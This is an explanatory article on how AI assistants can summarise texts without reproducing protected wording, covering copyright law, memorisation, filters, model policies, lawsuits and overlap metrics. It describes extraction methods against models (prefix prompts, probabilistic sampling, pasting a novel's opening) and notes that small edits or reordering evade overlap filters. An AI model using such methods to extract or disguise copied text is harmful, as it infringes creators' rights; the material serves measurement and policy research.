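# Training AI assistants to convey a text's content without reproducing its wording

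## What is being separated: a work's wording and its content

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a program that developers train on very large collections of text, including copyrighted books, news articles and song lyrics. Copyright protects a work's expression, which means its wording and sometimes, in fiction, its detailed plot and characters. It doesn't protect facts and ideas. Developers therefore have legal reasons to want an assistant that can explain, summarise and discuss a work but declines to reproduce it at length. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than a hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright, a growing number of them about what the systems output.

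Take a news paragraph, invented for the purpose:

> The Harrow Bridge shut at dusk on Tuesday, after a maintenance crew found a crack as long as a man's arm in the eastern pylon. By morning the 14,000 drivers who cross it every day had learned the back roads, all 22 miles of them. Ines Calloway, the county engineer, expects repairs to last until March.

Suppose a user asks an assistant what the article said. The assistant could recite the paragraph word for word. It could paraphrase closely: "The Harrow Bridge closed at nightfall on Tuesday, after a repair team discovered a crack the length of a man's arm in its east pylon. By morning the 14,000 motorists who use it daily had got to know the back roads, all 22 miles of them." It could summarise in new words: "A cracked pylon has closed Harrow Bridge since Tuesday evening. County engineer Ines Calloway expects the work to run until March,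 and in the meantime some 14,000 drivers a day have a 22-mile detour." Or it could refuse because the article is under copyright.

The assistant should give the summary, because it answers the question without reproducing the reporter's sentences. The recitation also answers the question, but it can substitute for the article. The close paraphrase is less safe than it looks, because it keeps the comparison with a man's arm, the turn of phrase about the back roads and the order of the sentences, and changes only the small words around them. The refusal protects the wording but withholds facts that anyone is free to repeat.

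### Facts, ideas and expression in law

In the United States, the distinction rests on subsection (b) of the U.S. Code's *Subject matter of copyright* (17 U.S.C. 102). The section protects original works of authorship, but subsection (b) excludes any idea, procedure, concept, principle or discovery, whatever form the work gives it. The subsection doesn't mention facts. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991) addresses why copyright doesn't protect them either.

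Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published a directory of its subscribers. Feist, a publisher of larger directories, copied 1,309 of the listings, including four fake ones that Rural had planted to catch copying. Rural sued and lost. The Supreme Court reasoned that copyright requires originality and that a person who first reports a fact has discovered it, not created it. Names, towns and telephone numbers were facts, and putting them in alphabetical order took no creativity.

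A writer of factual prose still owns the words, and also the selection and arrangement of the facts if these show some originality. The Court called the protection of factual compilations "thin". It also cited its earlier ruling on President Ford's autobiography, that others could copy the bare historical facts but not Ford's "subjective descriptions and portraits of public figures". The Ninth Circuit's *17.4 Copyright—Subject Matter—Ideas and Expression*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, limits copyright to the expression of an idea or fact.

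In news, then, the line is fairly sharp. The closure, the crack, the 14,000 drivers and the March date are free. The arm and the back roads belong to the reporter. The *Feist* opinion quotes a 1918 decision, *International News Service v. Associated Press*, in which the Court described the news in an article as "the history of the day", distinct from the article itself. (The Associated Press won that case anyway, on grounds outside copyright, so a publisher's legal options don't end where copyright does.)

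Fiction has no such freely usable facts, since the author made up the events. An orphan discovering he is a wizard is an idea that any novelist may use, while the text of the first *Harry Potter* book is expression. Between them, in order of increasing specificity, are the outline of the plot, the sequence of scenes, the particular characters and the turns of a conversation, and no formula determines where idea becomes expression. American courts ask whether two works are substantially similar, and Lemley and Cooper note that the tests vary between circuits and rely in part on the response of a lay observer. Changing the words does not necessarily avoid infringement, which can extend to disguised copying. An assistant that retells a novel scene by scene without repeating a sentence may therefore still be engaged in what is called non-literal copying.

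An example in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2024) shows how gradual the change is from copying a text's wording to conveying its content. The researchers compare a short passage about Harry Potter's parents and the Dursleys with three copies. The first is exact, and the second swaps a few words, such as "sibling" for "sister" and "spouse" for "husband". The third recasts nearly every sentence but keeps every event, and the researchers count all three as undesirable. Yet their sample of an acceptable summary also reports that Lily and James are Harry's parents and lived far from the Dursleys. It differs from the third copy mainly in being shorter and leaving out some detail. The third copy would be much easier to defend if the passage described real people.

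### How a model produces text, and why it memorises some of it

A language model handles text as tokens, chunks that are often a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. In an example from Lemley and Cooper, "cat" may get a higher probability than "moon" after "The dog barked at the". A separate procedure, decoding, then selects one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same output each time. Most assistants instead sample at random according to the probabilities, so "Harry" might usually lead to "Potter" but occasionally to "Truman".

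The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a passage y of n tokens following a prompt p, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, write this, in effect, as

P(y | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Because token probabilities multiply, a 50-token passage comes out exactly about once in 10¹⁵ attempts if each token has a probability of one half, which is already high for ordinary prose. If each has a probability of 0.99, the passage comes out about 60% of the time. So a model that regularly reproduces a long, distinctive passage must give almost every token a probability close to 1, and the usual explanation is that it learned to do so in training. Memorisation means that the model gives a specific training text far more probability than the general predictability of language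 would account for. It is a property of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and exists whether or not anyone prompts the model for the text. Cooper and James Grimmelmann argue in *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) that researchers' success in reliably extracting such copies can't be coincidence.

Memorisation is also very uneven. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B can generate nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from a short opening snippet, but the same procedure failed on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in its training data. (Failure to draw a text out is not proof that the model hasn't memorised it.)

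Repetition is the best-attested cause of memorisation. A famous book appears in training data many times, in pirated copies, excerpts and quotations, and each exposure makes the model more likely to produce the same tokens. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reports that memorisation increases more than proportionally with the number of copies, and that models trained on data containing duplicates generated ten times as many memorised tokens as models trained on data with duplicates removed. Larger models also memorise more, and need fewer passes over the data to do so.

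Neither factor settles whether a model will memorise a given text. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) has a separate category for memorised passages that occur five times or fewer in the training set, so a model can memorise a text without heavy repetition. Conversely, *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, found no verbatim memorisation of test passages even after 128 exposures. The developers had trained the models with "goldfish loss", which leaves selected tokens out of the training signal, so the models were never trained to predict every token of a passage.

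### One set of weights for the fact and the sentence

Training has a single objective, to predict the next token. When the model reaches "expects repairs to last until" in the bridge paragraph, training adjusts the weights to make "March" more probable. This adjustment moves the model towards both knowing when the repairs end and reciting the sentence, and the objective doesn't distinguish between the two.

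Training can separate content from wording when the same facts appear in varied wording. If thirty reporters describe the closure in their own words, the training updates all reinforce the March date but favor different phrasings. If thirty websites carry the same article, the updates reinforce its wording along with the date.

Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, tested something close to this. They distinguish verbatim memorisation, where the model reproduces the exact tokens, from factual memorisation, where it can answer questions about what a document said. With a language model's help, they wrote documents about made-up events in five styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries, and mixed them into ordinary web text at a rate of 5%. On multiple-choice questions about the events, models trained on these varied documents improved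 most, while those trained on bare structured outlines of the same events improved least, although they had fitted the outlines almost perfectly.

So a model can memorise a text's wording without gaining much usable knowledge, and the researchers note that models very often learn facts without memorising any document that states them. The experiment was not fully controlled, because there were few outlines and the models saw them more often. Scores also rose on questions about events the models had never seen, which suggests that some of the gain came from learning the material's style.

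Wording is hard to remove cleanly once a model has memorised it. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained small models on simple children's stories, repeating 100 of them 128 times, and then tried to disable the neurons responsible for the repeated stories. This reduced the models' general ability to predict text more than removing planted strings of random tokens, which did little damage. The memorised stories relied on the same components as the rest of the model's English. The researchers also prove, for a simplified model, that ordinary training favours this overlap. Unlike a single fact, a memorised paragraph also depends on many triggers spread through the model, according to the review of earlier work in *Guess or Recall?* (2025).

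In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) give the most direct evidence that a model's recall of facts suffers along with its recall of wording. They took a 7-billion-parameter model and removed the components of certain weight matrices that matter little on average across many inputs, on the theory that memorised text depends on those components. The table shows the edited model's performance as a share of the original's.

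| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering questions with the source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The edit nearly eliminated recitation, but the model also lost between a seventh and a quarter of its factual recall. Accuracy on common facts, such as a country's largest city, barely changed, while accuracy on the least frequent kind, such as who runs a given company, fell by 78%. The engineer's name and the March date in the bridge story are rare facts, which a model may have seen in only a handful of documents. The result shows that recitation and recall of rare facts rely on similar mechanisms. But the edit targeted a whole class of weights rather than any particular text, so the result doesn't rule out a method that could remove one sentence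 and keep its fact.

### Where a developer can intervene

The earliest place to act is the model's behaviour. A developer can put a rule about copyrighted text in the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. The developer can also train the model further, either to decline requests for long protected passages (refusal tuning) or to prefer a reworded version to the original (paraphrase preference training). These methods leave the memorised text in the weights, and developers hope the model won't produce it.

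During decoding, software can check each candidate token. If the token would complete a run of words from a blocklist of protected texts, the software can take the next most probable token instead. The model then continues from a word that the original author didn't choose.

An output filter works on text that the model has already produced. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has an optional filter that compares a suggestion and its surrounding code (about 150 characters) with public code. If they match or nearly match, the filter withholds the suggestion.

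The last approach, unlearning, changes a trained model's weights so that it behaves as if it had never seen the chosen texts. This goes further than copyright requires, because copyright doesn't protect the facts in those texts. Wei and colleagues therefore judge each method partly by whether the model can still answer questions about the articles it must no longer reproduce.

### Text from memory and text from the prompt

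A model can also output a protected passage that isn't in its weights by copying it from the prompt. Many assistants search the web or a document store and add what they find to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, and users paste in articles themselves. Cooper and colleagues asked a model to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 comparable passages it had never seen. It reproduced both sets at the same rate, which shows that such copying depends little on what the model has memorized.

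Which remedies can work depends on whether the model memorized the text or received it during the conversation. Unlearning doesn't prevent a model from copying an article that a search tool just fetched, whereas an instruction, a check during decoding or an output filter can act in both cases. The source also affects what the assistant should do. A user who pastes in a draft and asks for spelling corrections wants nearly every word back, but if the draft matches a protected text, a filter that checks only for such matches would wrongly block the response.

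Supplied text has a clear advantage for factual accuracy. In the weight-editing experiment above, the model that had lost much of its recall answered almost as well as before when it was given the source. An assistant could in principle hold little of a newspaper's wording in its weights and look up the facts when a user asks. But each lookup puts the reporter's full sentences in the prompt, where the assistant can copy them.

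## Deciding what the assistant may reproduce

The developer needs a rule for how many of a reporter's sentences the assistant may repeat, whether they come from the model's weights or from a search result. Copyright law doesn't supply one that a model could apply mechanically. In the United States, most of the questions fall under fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much was copied and how important that part was, and the effect on the market for the original. A judge does this after the fact, with evidence from both sides, but an assistant has to answer within seconds, usually without knowing who is asking or why. The developer therefore has to settle most of the question in advance.

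### The choices a written rule has to make

Almost every discussion of a text needs some quotation. A critic who quotes a sentence to discuss it has a much stronger claim to fair use than someone who wants that sentence and the next forty instead of buying the book. A rule can cap the length of a quotation or tie it to a purpose such as commentary. Software can check length. Purpose is closer to what courts consider, but a user can easily make one up. Either limit has to apply across the whole conversation, because a user who gets two sentences per request can ask fifty times.

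A limit on quoted words that suits novels doesn't suit songs or poems, because forty words is a negligible part of a novel but may be the entire chorus of a song, and a whole haiku is only about a dozen words. Rules therefore tend to treat lyrics and poems separately. One argument for looser rules on lyrics is that websites display the words of most popular songs, so a refusal only sends the user to a search engine. The argument against is that some of those sites pay for licences, and an assistant that reproduces lyrics for free competes with them.

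Public-domain text, such as Keats's poems, is usually the easy category because anyone may reproduce it. But a recent translation of an old poem has its own copyright, and copyright terms differ between countries. Hermann Hesse's *Der Steppenwolf* (1927) is in the public domain in the United States but remains under copyright in Germany until the end of 2032, because protection there lasts for 70 years after the author's death. For licensed text, the licence may cover only one product or one kind of display. The text itself doesn't contain that information, so the surrounding software has to supply it to the model.

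The assistant should have more freedom to reproduce text that the user supplies. Someone who pastes in an article for translation already has it, so the assistant gives no new access, even though copyright reserves translation rights to the author. But a user can also paste the first page of a novel and ask the assistant to continue, which is a method researchers use to extract memorised text. A sensible rule would let the assistant reproduce the words the user pasted, but not the words that follow them in the original.

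A user who asks for the text of a paywalled article often wants the facts in it, which copyright doesn't protect. A rule should treat such articles separately from lyrics, because a summary of a news story may be all the reader wanted, while a summary of a song is a poor substitute for its lyrics. The better the assistant conveys an article's content, the less reason the user has to subscribe, and copyright in the wording gives the newspaper little protection against that.

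### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) places a rule on respecting creators at the "root" level, so neither users nor businesses that build on OpenAI's models can switch it off. Under this one-sentence rule, the assistant should respect creators' work and intellectual property while still trying to help the user. In one example, a user asks for the lyrics of a song that is not in the public domain, and the model declines to provide the full lyrics but offers an analysis of the themes. In another, a user asks to see a news article at a given link, and the model replies that it can't bypass paywalls and asks what information the user is looking for.

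The creators' rule has no word limit, and declining the "full lyrics" leaves open whether one verse would be acceptable. The provisions around it are stricter. The rule falls under restricted content, which the Spec does not permit on the basis of context such as historical interest. The only exception lets the model translate, summarise, reformat or correct text the user has directly provided. The model may not use a title or web address to fetch the material. The Spec also treats disallowed text as the same text when it is in cipher, written backwards or in another language. An assistant may therefore translate a chapter the user has pasted, but translating a protected novel from memory would break the rule.

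OpenAI reasons that transforming a text the user already has adds little harm, and that the model should assume the user had the right to supply it. The ban on other exceptions fits copyright badly, because fair use depends mostly on context. A literature student who asks for two lines by a living poet has a better claim than the category allows. OpenAI probably had in mind weapons recipes and private data, the category's own examples.

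OpenAI revised the Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the guidance now follows five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and judged them philosophically and practically similar. The new version keeps the hierarchy of authority but changes the stated purpose of root-level rules, putting more emphasis on preventing violations of applicable law. If anything, this strengthens the basis for a copyright rule. The wording and examples above come from the 2025 version, so anyone who depends on the details should check them against the new text.

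Anthropic's constitution, which the company published in January 2026 to describe the character and values it wants Claude to have, is looser. Under it, Claude should care about creators' rights and not help infringe them, while recognising that most engagement with existing works, such as analysis, brief quotation and parody, can be legitimate. This is closer to how fair use works than OpenAI's category is, but it leaves more to the model's judgment in each conversation.

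Numerical limits appear in lower-level operating instructions. When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, the programmer Simon Willison wrote about leaked instructions for its web-search tool, which were not part of Anthropic's published system prompts. They allowed one quotation per response, of fewer than fifteen words, and no song lyrics. They also forbade summaries of thirty words or more that could displace the original. The summary of the bridge story in the previous section has 34 words and contains only facts, so a model that went by word count alone would withhold it. Short limits are a reasonable precaution for a tool that gives the model whole articles, but they prohibit more than copyright law does.

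### The European commitment on safeguards

In July 2025 the European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. Under its copyright chapter, signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing manner. They also commit to prohibit infringing uses in their terms of service or, for open-source models, to alert users in the documentation that such uses are prohibited. These commitments apply whether a developer uses the model in its own product or supplies it to another company.

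The code prescribes no method or threshold, so a developer that follows it still has to write its own rule for what the assistant may reproduce. The code doesn't require a model to avoid all reproduction, because lawful quotation doesn't infringe. The safeguard concerns training content, so it doesn't clearly cover an article that a search tool fetches.

### Books: rulings made without infringing outputs

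In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training Claude on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not (Loeb & Loeb, *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, 2025). The authors who sued hadn't claimed that Claude gave users infringing copies of their books. Anthropic had put filtering software between the model and its users, and Alsup observed that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, but the settlement left claims over outputs open.

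In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, though largely because the thirteen authors presented weak evidence of market harm. Meta's expert used prompts designed to make its Llama models recite the authors' books and never got more than about fifty words from any book. Plaintiff Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* was also hard to extract in the research described earlier, unlike the first *Harry Potter* book. The finding is therefore about those plaintiffs' books, and a different author could bring much stronger evidence against Meta.

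Neither judge decided whether an assistant may recite a protected work. They didn't fully agree about training, according to The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026). Chhabria gave much more weight to the possibility that AI-written works would flood the market and reduce sales of the originals, which could happen even if no output copied a sentence from them.

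### Lyrics: Munich and San Jose

In the first major European ruling on recited text, on November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court decided in favour of GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine German songs in response to simple prompts. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts, only what they have learned from the training data as a whole, and that the user who writes the prompt is responsible for the output. The court rejected both arguments. It held that the memorised lyrics were reproductions inside the model, that the EU's exception for text and data mining didn't cover them, and that OpenAI was responsible for the outputs because the prompts did so little to determine them.

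The German music site laut.de reported in *KI-Urteil* (2026) that OpenAI's appeal against the judgment was still pending on July 31, 2026. It also reported that the Munich court had again ruled largely for GEMA, this time against the music generator Suno over six songs including "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". That judgment, also open to appeal, bars Suno from copying the songs or training on them without consent.

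The closest American counterpart is *Concord v. Anthropic*, which Universal Music, Concord and ABKCO brought in 2023 and which now covers the lyrics of 499 songs. In March 2026 the publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee, in San Jose, to rule in their favour on part of the case without a trial. According to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026), they argue that Claude has reproduced the lyrics on request and has also generated distorted versions and AI-written substitutes. They say *Bartz* and *Kadrey* were different because the plaintiffs in those cases showed no infringing output. They also argue that Anthropic added guardrails against infringing output only after they sued.

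Anthropic replied in April with its own motion, arguing that lyrics were a small part of a vast amount of web text, that training on them was transformative, and that it had guardrails all along and later strengthened them. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), the company also argues about outputs, saying that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer and that the publishers' own agents wrote many of the prompts at issue. The last point has some force, because a lyric that only an investigator requested displaced no sale, but it is a weaker answer to the claim that the model could have given the lyric to anyone.

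The two sides also draw opposite conclusions from the guardrails. In October 2025 Lee let the publishers proceed with claims that Anthropic was liable for its users' infringement. Complete Music Update's *Anthropic's own guardrails revive full copyright lawsuit from litigious music publishers* reports that Lee took the guardrails as a sign that Anthropic knew users were generating lyrics. The publishers have since dropped those claims, but PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) reports that they now use the same evidence to argue that Anthropic itself does the copying, because if it can block lyrics, it controls what Claude produces. *Bartz* suggests that safeguards reduce legal risk, though a developer might conclude the opposite from the publishers' case. The filter in *Bartz* helped keep infringing outputs out of the case altogether,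 and a company without safeguards would have to defend the outputs themselves.

Lee heard the motions on October 21, 2026. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that Lee appeared open to the fair use defence and suggested that AI lyrics mixing several sources might qualify. Lee was more critical at a further hearing on October 30, calling Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complaining of getting no clear answers about the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer': Fair Use Fight Irks Anthropic Judge*. No ruling had appeared by early December. In a separate suit over more than 20,000 songs, a California federal judge dismissed the claims on November 4 but let the publishers amend them, as Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports.

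The judge's complaint about categories is useful for drafting rules. A policy that mentions only "lyrics" doesn't make clear whether it covers a full lyric, a lyric with a few wrong words, a new song in the same style, or a discussion of the song's meaning.

### Whether the model itself is a copy

Under the Munich court's first finding, memorised lyrics inside the weights are a reproduction, so a developer can infringe even if the assistant never recites them. American law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which people can perceive or reproduce it, directly or with the help of a machine. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that a model which has memorised a text fits that definition, much as a compressed file does, even though nobody can locate the text inside it. London's High Court took a narrower view in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* in November 2025, holding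 that an image model which stores none of the training pictures is not an infringing copy of them.

Lemley and Cooper's phrase "probabilistic copies" captures why it is hard to say when a model counts as a copy of a text. A file on a disk yields its text every time, but a model yields a passage with some probability, anywhere from near certainty to almost nothing. When that probability is high, it is hard to deny that the model is a copy of the passage. If a tiny probability were enough, almost any text would count, including texts the model has never seen, because random sampling gives nearly every sequence of words some chance of appearing. A court that accepts the theory has to decide how likely the reproduction must be and how much effort the person prompting may put in.

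A written policy about answers therefore can't resolve every legal concern. Even if an assistant declines every request for lyrics, a German court could regard its underlying model as containing them. A developer worried about that has to change the training or the weights.

### How detailed a summary may be

Summaries raise the problem of non-literal copying most directly. On October 27, 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan refused to dismiss the authors' claims over ChatGPT's outputs in *Authors Guild v. OpenAI*. The examples included a summary of George R. R. Martin's *A Game of Thrones* and an outline for an alternative sequel to one of his books. Stein held that a reasonable jury could find them substantially similar to the novels because they drew on Martin's plot, characters and setting. He left the question of fair use for later.

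The law professor Matthew Sag objected that the same reasoning would put Wikipedia's plot summaries in doubt. Readers have long treated a few paragraphs of plot as harmless, and libraries, reviewers and teachers depend on them. But American courts had found detailed plot summaries infringing well before AI. In 1993 a federal appeals court ruled against the publisher of a guide to the television series *Twin Peaks* that closely retold eight episodes, in far more detail than an encyclopedia entry. Stein's decision also came at an early stage, when the court considers only whether the claim is plausible, and an ordinary plot summary may well be fair use.

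News summaries should be safer, because nobody owns the events they report. In April 2025 Stein dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting over bullet-point abridgments of its articles, because the abridgments differed too much from the originals in style and structure. But in November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon of the same court let a group of news publishers proceed with a claim against the AI company Cohere over what they called "substitutive summaries", which Cohere's assistant produced with the help of web search. Cohere argued that the summaries conveyed only facts, but McMahon found it plausible that some also followed the originals' expression and structure.

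The two news rulings are compatible because both depend on how much of the reporter's selection, order and phrasing remained, not on length alone. An assistant should therefore build a news summary around the user's question instead of shortening the article paragraph by paragraph. A request for "the detour and the reopening date" almost automatically gives the bridge story a new order, while "Summarise this article in detail" makes the model more likely to keep the original one. In fiction, the author invented the events, so reordering them helps less and the amount of detail matters more.

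### Why a character count is not a legal limit

Engineers need a number, because a program can't weigh four factors each time a model produces a word. GitHub's Copilot compares about 150 characters of code at a time. The figure of 160 characters appears in a 2021 German statute on platforms where users upload content. The statute presumes that certain small uses are lawful, including up to 160 characters of a text, so that platforms don't block them automatically. The presumption applies only if the upload meets further conditions, such as containing less than half of the original work and combining it with other content. The statute regulates upload filters and gives no permission to AI developers.

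American law sets no fixed number of words that may be copied. The Supreme Court found that *The Nation* magazine infringed copyright by quoting about 300 words from the book-length manuscript of President Ford's autobiography, partly because those words were the heart of the book. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Infopaq* (2009) that an eleven-word extract can be protected if it reflects the author's own intellectual creation. But a critic may lawfully quote several hundred words where the argument needs them.

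The opening sentence of the bridge story, with the crack as long as a man's arm, has 126 characters, and the other two sentences are shorter. A filter that responds only to 150 matching characters would let any one of them through, so an assistant that gave the three in separate answers would reproduce the whole paragraph. The same filter would block a public-domain sonnet or a long passage from a statute unless the developer had kept such texts off the blocklist.

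Thresholds can still be useful. A lower threshold catches more copying but also interrupts more legitimate quotation. A developer can defend a threshold as a choice about which mistakes to tolerate, but not as proof that any output below it is lawful.

### A rule applied to six requests

A workable rule for a general-purpose assistant might read as follows. The limits in it are conventions too, on the cautious side.

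> The assistant may freely convey facts, ideas and arguments, in new words and in an order that suits the question. It may quote protected text where the answer needs the exact wording, up to two sentences from any one work in a conversation, or one line of a song or short poem. It may recite public-domain text in full and licensed text as the licence allows. It may edit or translate what the user supplies, but must not add protected text to it from memory or the web. It may describe the plot of a protected story, but must not retell it scene by scene. When it declines a request, it should offer the closest alternative the rule permits.

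| Request | What the assistant does | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A link to the paywalled bridge story, with "show me the article" | Declines to print the article, and gives the closure, the detour and the March date if it can find them in open sources | The facts are free and the reporter's sentences aren't |
| "Quote the line about the crack, I'm writing about similes in news reports" | Quotes the one sentence, with credit | The user's point depends on the exact words |
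| "Full lyrics to this year's number one" | Declines, explains what the song is about, and quotes a line if the discussion needs it | A few lines are much of the work |
| "Recite Keats's 'To Autumn'" | Recites all of it | The poem is in the public domain |
| A pasted magazine article, with "put this into Spanish" | Translates the whole text and stops where it stops | The user already has the article |
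| "Retell this new novel chapter by chapter, with all the scenes, so I needn't buy it" | Gives the premise, the main turns of the plot and the themes in a few paragraphs | A full retelling copies invented events and could replace the book |

The last answer is the least certain. After *Authors Guild v. OpenAI*, a cautious developer might want a single paragraph, while a teacher preparing a class could reasonably ask for much more. The translation is also less clear-cut, because the assistant has to take the user's word for where the article came from. In the bridge request, the rule works only if the assistant has the facts and states them correctly.

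## Measuring how much protected wording a model can reproduce

A rule that allows two quoted sentences but forbids a recitation is of little use unless the developer can measure copying. To do this, the developer scores answers using simple comparisons of their words with the source, then estimates how often the model would produce an answer that scores badly. Small edits to the wording can keep any of these comparisons from detecting copying.

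### Scoring one answer against its source

The bridge story opens with a sentence of 25 words:

> The Harrow Bridge shut at dusk on Tuesday, after a maintenance crew found a crack as long as a man's arm in the eastern pylon.

Suppose an assistant produces a lightly edited copy:

> The Harrow Bridge closed at dusk on Tuesday, after a repair crew found a crack as long as a man's arm in the east pylon.

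The longest common substring is the longest unbroken run of words that both texts share, ignoring capitals and punctuation. Here it is the 12 words from "crew" to "in the". Accumulated common substrings are the total number of words in all shared runs of at least a chosen length. With a minimum of three words, "The Harrow Bridge" adds 3, "at dusk on Tuesday, after a" adds 6 and the longest run adds 12, so 21 of the 25 words count as copied.

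ROUGE-L, a score originally meant for grading summaries, uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. These two sentences are each 25 words long and share 22 words in order. Recall is 22 divided by the length of the source, and precision is 22 divided by the length of the answer. The usual score combines the two as 2 × 22 / (25 + 25) = 0.88.

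Developers also measure the share of responses that contain a quote longer than a chosen length. Calculating that share requires several responses, so the table adds four more.

| Answer | Longest shared run | Words in shared runs of three or more | ROUGE-L | Quote of ten words or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The light edit | 12 words | 21 of 25 | 0.88 | Yes |
| The close paraphrase from the first section ("closed at nightfall … a crack the length of a man's arm") | 4 words | 11 of 25 | 0.60 | No |
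| The original with its halves swapped ("After a maintenance crew … the Harrow Bridge shut at dusk on Tuesday") | 17 words | 25 of 25 | 0.68 | Yes |
| The original inside a 225-word answer | 25 words | 25 of 25 | 0.20 | Yes |
| "A cracked pylon has closed Harrow Bridge since Tuesday evening" | 2 words | 0 of 25 | 0.17 | No |

Three of the five responses, or 60%, contain a quote of at least ten words. If the minimum is raised to 15 words, the light edit no longer counts and the share falls to 40%. The share also doesn't reflect how much each answer quotes, so an answer with one ten-word quote counts the same as one that recites a chapter.

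Changing a word every so often keeps the longest common substring short. The close paraphrase has no shared run longer than four words, although anyone who had read the article would recognise the sentence. The accumulated total detects this copying a little better, but it depends on the minimum run length, and a minimum of five words would reduce it to zero. Swapping the halves of the sentence lowers ROUGE-L to 0.68 without altering a word, because ROUGE-L counts only words in their original order. Placing the exact sentence inside a long answer lowers the score much further, to 0.20, which is hardly more than the honest summary scores. Recall alone would still be 1, so anyone using ROUGE-L to look for copying should report recall separately.

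All these scores compare wording, so none of them can detect non-literal copying. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) makes the same point about extraction tests, which measure literal reproduction and not the reuse of ideas or narrative structure. It argues that literal reproduction is the right thing to measure for factual works, whose protection is so thin that only verbatim or nearly verbatim copying infringes. A low score is much weaker evidence against infringement for a novel, because non-literal copying of a novel can also infringe.

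### The prefix test and its probabilistic version

To find out what a model has memorised, researchers usually take 100 tokens of its training text, give the model the first 50 (the prefix), and check whether it continues with exactly the next 50 (about 38 words). The test normally uses greedy decoding, so a single run gives a yes-or-no result. Developers often report the results when they release a model.

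Greedy decoding, which always takes the model's most likely next token, can miss a passage that the model is able to reproduce. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage on which the open model Pythia 12B got the first 36 tokens right. The correct 37th token was only the second most likely, so greedy decoding took a different one and diverged from the passage. Had it taken the correct token, every remaining token of the passage would have been the most likely one. With random sampling, the model produces the whole continuation 16.2% of the time.

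Hayes and colleagues therefore replace the yes or no with p, the probability of the exact continuation. Computing p requires no sampling: the researcher feeds the true text to the model, reads off the probability of each correct token and multiplies them together. The chance that the passage appears at least once in n independent attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, p is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but roughly 40% of runs of 100 samples will contain the passage at least once, and about 580 attempts give a 95% chance of producing it. The passage in the earlier example, with 0.99 per token, appears in about 60% of single attempts and needs only four to reach 95%. Greedy decoding would produce both passages every time, because a token with a probability of 0.9 or more is always the most likely one. The standard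 test can therefore overstate the risk to users as well as understate it.

Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by sampling 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched the formula's predictions. They leave developers to choose acceptable values of n and p, which depend on the text. For a popular assistant, n can be very large, because a million users who each ask once make a million attempts.

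The calculation needs the model's token probabilities, which commercial assistants often don't provide. It also works better on models that continue a text than on chatbots, which tend to reply to it. Most of the detailed evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### Books in open-weight models

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied probabilistic extraction to 200 books and 14 models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and others used for training. The researchers tested a 100-token passage starting at every tenth character of each book, which gave about 27,000 overlapping passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extracted if the model would produce its second half verbatim at least once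 in 1,000 attempts. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall inside the second half of at least one extracted passage.

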